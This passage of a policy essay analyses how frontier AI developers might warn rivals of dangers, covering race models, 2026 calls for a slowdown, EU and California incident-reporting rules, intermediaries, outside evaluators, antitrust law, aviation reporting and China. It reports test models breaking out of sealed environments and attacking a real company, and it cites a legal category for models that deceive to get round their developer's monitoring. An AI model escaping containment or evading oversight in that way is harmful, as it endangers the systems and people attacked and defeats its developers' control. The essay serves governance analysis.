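| 10% a year | About 40 months |

Detection speed therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. In this example, a warning that raised the firms' estimate from 6% to 7% would support pacing as much as halving the delay. Firms with slightly different estimates of the danger could also disagree about whether their agreement is safe to keep.

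Other models give less reason for hope. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster has little effect on a race, even if it convinces everyone of the danger, unless it also changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by making developers legally liable for harm. That model assumes that the winner takes almost everything, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model both firms keep earning. The AI industry currently looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, since several companies sell AI systems of similar ability, but companies that expect a decisive winner may behave as if the winner will take almost everything.

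*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three developers that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the risk they create. In an illustrative calculation, they pass through the period of most rapid progress in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. Restraint by one developer doesn't slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but the difference between them helps explain why a developer might support a rule for everyone and refuse to slow down alone.

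### What developers said in 2026

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies made nearly the same argument in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that no single developer could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and they urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported more than 1,200 signatures, and Fudenberg and Koh give a later total of 1,386.

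Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range is more hopeful, because each firm there prefers to slow down if it can count on the other to do the same. Developers in that range need assurance about their rivals more than further evidence of danger.

Altman's tone had changed by then. He told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". His April joke was about Anthropic's motives, so he hadn't necessarily changed his mind about the danger. But an accident at his own company seems to have affected him more than a competitor's announcement did.

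On September 12, Amodei called for a global slowdown. He wrote that developers should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The four companies took this position within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

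In his plan, Amodei asked developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices and company laptops. He also called for government regulation and for coordination between countries, eventually including authoritarian ones. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to hosting evaluators. Hosting them is a real concession and could shorten the delay before rivals learn of a secret acceleration, but a company can do it without slowing down.

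Huamani wrote that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Meta employees had signed the July letter, but Isaac didn't name Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the executives who endorsed Amodei's proposal. If a large developer stays out, the others have less reason to expect that their own restraint will slow the race.

On November 30, the leaders repeated their calls within hours of each other. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, interpreted this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of their column, gives the details:

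- Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.
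- Hassabis endorsed a call for global action by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham.

Amodei argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. OpenAI asked for limits on the same day, so at least part of the disagreement must be about which limits to impose and who should design them.

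None of the leaders appears to have responded to this agreement with a lasting slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and tests in the summer, but those pauses followed accidents with their own models. In February, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

Continued racing doesn't prove that a company disbelieves its own warnings, because even a sincere company in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range would refuse to slow down alone. A sceptic could still conclude that the calls for pacing are not credible, since a company that expects no law to pass can win goodwill by asking for one.

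A follower can learn more by looking at who would lose out under the proposed rules. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative equilibrium, the leader may have to give up its lead. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait could have a similar effect if it applied only to the most capable models, because followers could narrow the gap while the leader waited. If every developer had to wait equally long, the leader would keep most of its advantage, and a follower would have more reason to suspect its motives.

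## What could make warnings less dependent on rivals' goodwill?

No public rule requires an AI developer to warn its competitors about a danger. The European Union and California require reports of some serious incidents, but those reports go to governments, which don't have to pass them on. Other arrangements would use an intermediary to carry warnings privately, or outside evaluators to confirm them. These measures address different failures: a leader may stay silent, followers may doubt its warning, they may believe it but do nothing, or it may never reach them. Getting warnings to followers is probably the easiest problem to fix, because regulators and testing institutes already learn of dangers that followers don't know about.

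### Reports that the law requires

Mandatory reporting is a remedy for silence. Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The clock starts when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
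| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the basic facts, such as what happened, who suffered harm and which model was involved. The developer can leave its root-cause analysis until the final report, which is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Until then, it must send updates at least every four weeks. This division is sensible because OpenAI needed 36 days to publish its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, but its short first statement was enough for Anthropic to start searching.

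A report to the AI Office doesn't automatically reach other developers, because the code's reporting rules don't name them as recipients. Under the same rules, signatories should watch the media, research papers and incident databases for incidents, but a confidential report wouldn't appear there. Other developers could still be warned in two indirect ways, though neither obliges the AI Office to act. The first report has a place for the developer to recommend what the authorities should do, so the developer could ask the AI Office to alert others. The AI Office can also issue guidance, which signatories have to take into account when they list the risks of their own models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

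Even so, a single recipient of incident reports can notice patterns that no company can see. If several of Irregular's customers had each reported a break-in during a hacking test, the AI Office could have worked out that they shared a supplier. The European Commission has published a template for these reports (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*), which should make them easier to compare.

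Companies may still hesitate to report for fear of punishment. The Commission says a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The office can share reports with other parts of government, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymized summary once a year. Annual publication is too slow to warn a follower six months behind, which could release a model with the same danger before the summary came out.

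### Whether these rules covered the 2026 break-ins

It isn't clear that either law applied to the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026, because they happened during testing.

Much of the EU code's wording suggests that the duty to report covered the break-in. The five-day rule mentions cyberattacks, the duty applies to the "entire model lifecycle", and the code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. But the AI Act, on which the code rests, defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property. A company could argue that a break-in with little damage doesn't qualify. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A regulator might argue that a test became real-world testing when the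 model attacked a real company.

The Commission may have to settle the question soon. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

If the five-day rule did apply, it would have made little difference to OpenAI, which went public within two days of its security alert. It would have mattered more for Google, which Irregular alerted in late July. Google's report would have been due in early August, about six weeks before its public statement. The AI Office would have known much sooner, but Google's competitors would not. Meta refused to sign the code, so its deadlines didn't bind Meta, although the Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2, after the first disclosures.

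California's law fits the incidents less well. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. One category requires no harm and covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment during a test of hacking skill, so that incident might qualify if the escape involved deception. Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open, so that incident probably wouldn't.

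### Confidential exchange through an intermediary

An intermediary can let a leader that might otherwise stay silent warn others without going public. It can also reach companies that the leader wouldn't contact itself. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel to defenders sharply reduced the chance that a public warning would lead a rival to speed up. But that channel kept the rival uninformed, whereas an intermediary for developers is meant to inform rivals.

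The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues for keeping information sharing between companies separate from legal reports. It describes information sharing as continuous, mutual and dependent on trust, whereas incident reporting is one-way, follows a specific event and usually fulfils a legal duty. The brief warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report. Partly for that reason, and partly because a broad legal duty could bury serious incidents under minor ones, it assigns near misses and other early signs mainly to voluntary sharing.

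The argument is reasonable, but it leaves some of the most useful warnings to the companies' goodwill. For example, the brief would let OpenAI choose whether to share information about the unauthorized internet access its staff noticed in late May, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI shared it. A voluntary system can't help when a company hasn't understood what it has seen. A legal duty might not have helped either, though a rule that listed "a test model reached the internet without permission" as a reportable event would have required no interpretation.

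The brief also describes how the Forum tries to make leaders less afraid of helping competitors. Members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing safety tests and detecting attacks. This should discourage a rival from using a jailbreak report to improve a commercial product. But the rival can still learn from a warning that the sender's AI has a new ability, and infer that the sender is ahead. In Ding's model, that inference causes pursuit.

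Followers outside the Frontier Model Forum gain nothing from these protections yet. In May the Forum was still working to include other developers and explore sharing with governments. It doesn't appear to plan to become a channel for compulsory reports, since it told a US government workshop that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a government intermediary in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), modelled on the practice of reporting software flaws privately to the people who can repair them. A coordinator in the US government would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities from "finders", including developers and outside testers, through voluntary or compulsory reports. It would pass the important reports to "defenders", who would analyse the danger and respond. The system is meant to give developers as well as the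 government an overview of dangerous capabilities and as much time as possible to prepare.

A coordinator of this kind could reach developers that the Forum excludes, but it would have to decide which of them to trust. Telling a careless follower that models can now do something dangerous might help the follower build a model that can do the same. Leaving out the sender's name would do little to protect the sender, because so few companies have frontier models that recipients could probably guess which one sent the warning.

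A better approach might be for a coordinator to ask every developer above some level of capability to run the same test before its next release, without saying who had failed it. Followers could still guess from the request that someone had found a problem, but they would also get evidence about their own models.

Government testing institutes could already pass warnings between developers. They examine models from several companies, and the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI in August about a problem that also involved a competitor's model. But the institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer that expected its results to reach competitors might stop cooperating. Sharing tests instead of results would reduce that risk.

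### Evaluators who can confirm a warning

Outside evaluators mainly help when followers doubt a warning. Suppose a leader announces that its unreleased model can carry out a complex attack on a power grid. Followers may suspect marketing, and the leader can't publish the details without helping attackers. An evaluator with access to the model could watch it attempt the attack in a simulation, examine the records, and publish only its verdict and how confident it is. Followers would learn that the danger was real without learning how the leader trained the model.

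The evaluator needs standing access for this to work quickly. Anthropic and METR signed an agreement for a review of the break-ins about two months after they started discussing it. An evaluator that already has accounts, contracts and security clearance can start on the day of the warning. If its contract allows it to publish, it can also report a danger the developer would rather not mention.

However, an evaluator that confirms a leader's warning also shows rivals that the leader's progress is real, which gives them a reason to catch up. A rival that dismissed the warning as marketing would have no such reason.

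The EU's code gives evaluators some of the independence they need. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and must not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days, although a serious risk can justify a longer delay. But these provisions cover only the monitoring of models after release, so they don't give evaluators ongoing access to the unreleased models where leading developers first discover new dangers.

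American companies have made a looser promise. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company will hire an independent auditor to check whether its internal controls work. A committee of the company's own board will then evaluate the auditor's reports.

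The accord includes xAI, which isn't a member of the Forum, but is unlikely to help followers much. The steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe would inform a company's directors about its controls but wouldn't require the company to tell competitors anything. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

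Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of them is law, but all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

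### Why competitors worry about antitrust law

A follower may believe a warning and still not act on it, because it would lose ground by slowing down alone. An agreement to slow down together would address that, but it could break antitrust law in the United States. Exchanging safety information carries much less antitrust risk.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without this weighing. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements to restrict output are usually treated the same way.

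Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to AI developers. Sharing incident reports and testing each other's models would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. The main danger is that a safety discussion could also reveal commercial plans, such as release dates or prices, which would make it easier for companies to collude. A warning about an unreleased model can easily reveal such plans, because the recipient will want to know when the model is coming out.

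An agreement to delay a model looks more like a restriction on output. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers pause work on similar models when one of them fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
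| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails | Considerable, and a court might condemn it per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer separately promises one auditor that it will pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

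A follower that reads a public warning in a leader's system card and decides by itself to hold back a model hasn't agreed to anything, so it should face little legal risk. The risk begins when companies promise each other that they will wait.

Good intentions may not make such a promise legal under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case as a reason courts and agencies arguably can't count safety benefits as offsetting harm to competition.

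The fear of lawsuits is realistic. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) on September 18, 2026, on behalf of subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal on September 12, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also cite the employees' July letter as a sign of earlier coordination.

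The case looks hard to win on the facts Huamani describes, since the executives endorsed an idea in public and none of the companies appears to have slowed down for long as a result. But it could still discourage executives from publicly agreeing with a rival's warning, which is one of the few ways followers can show they take it seriously.

### Proposals and official guidance

Felstead proposes two changes to the law. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research projects and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple the loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so the amendment would have to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review. Congress could also copy the exemption that lets companies exchange information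 about cyber threats under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models.

Regulators could act sooner. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bring back the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, with explicit protection for safety research. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a *business review*, in which it gives its view of a specific plan in advance. Neither the guidelines nor a review would stop private lawsuits such as the subscribers' case.

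On February 23, 2026, the agencies began considering new guidelines for collaboration between competitors, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They later extended the deadline for comments to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked the agencies to cover collaboration on AI safety and security specifically. The agencies don't appear to have issued the guidelines, and the experts whom the Chamber of Commerce consulted were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

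Officials were less friendly to an exemption. Amodei's September essay had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, and had opposed the withdrawal of the old guidelines, so guidance may have a better chance than an exemption. By October the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's answer in its title. (A moat here is a barrier that protects a company from competitors.)

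Critics of the companies shared this suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Chamber's experts were milder, but most also opposed an exemption. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

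Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work. Miller, a lawyer, also argued in September in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Antitrust law gives companies a better excuse for not agreeing to a pause than for not warning each other. The Forum's members have exchanged safety information since 2025 under rules designed to comply with that law. The International Center for Law & Economics repeats Felstead's suggestion that legal uncertainty may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models that year. That is possible, but each company also had commercial reasons to keep its unreleased models from a competitor. Official guidance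 would remove the legal excuse and help show which reason mattered more.

### What made aviation reporting work

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

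The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details, sends alerts about urgent hazards and puts the reports in a public database. The FAA also waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report to NASA within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

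The system succeeded because reporting protected the pilot and the lesson reached every airline. The Forum's brief recommends learning from aviation, but AI lacks several of the conditions that helped:

- **A recipient that doesn't punish.** The EU's AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the law, much as the FAA did in 1975. An institute that only tests models would be closer to NASA.
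- **A reward for reporting.** Pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting. The Commission's assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing is weaker than that.
- **Anonymity.** Removing a name works when thousands of pilots might have written the report. It works badly when only a few companies could have.
- **Little commercial value.** A confusing approach chart tells other airlines nothing about United's business plans. News of a model's new ability tells competitors a good deal.

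Whether the last condition holds depends on what the report is about. Irregular's faulty test environment resembled the approach at Dulles in that several companies used it and each could make the same mistake. A warning about it would have revealed little about anyone's next model. The same is true of reports on broken tests, failed monitors and flawed training environments. An AI version of the aviation system would probably work well for these reports, but much less well for reports that a company had discovered a dangerous capability. It could start with near misses, which few companies have to report now and which followers are likely to repeat.

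### Reaching followers in China

Existing private channels are less likely to reach Chinese developers than any other followers. No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Export controls may restrict the technical details American companies can share with them, and a company that accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models won't want to describe a new ability to them.

Governments could carry some warnings instead. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

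An incident channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers during a test, a quick explanation might stop China from treating it as a deliberate attack. The channel is less suited to routine safety warnings. A warning from an American developer would have to pass through the US and Chinese governments before it reached a Chinese developer, and either government might keep it secret for military reasons. The channel also depends on the American developer's goodwill, because no federal law yet requires the developer to report the incident to the US government.

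Chinese developers can already read public warnings, so the most dependable way to reach them is to publish more. Leaders could release safety tests that have become too easy for their own models, and testing institutes could publish more results on Chinese models, as the British and American institutes did with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. A company can also act more easily on a result about its own model than on a foreign competitor's warning, because its engineers can repeat the test.
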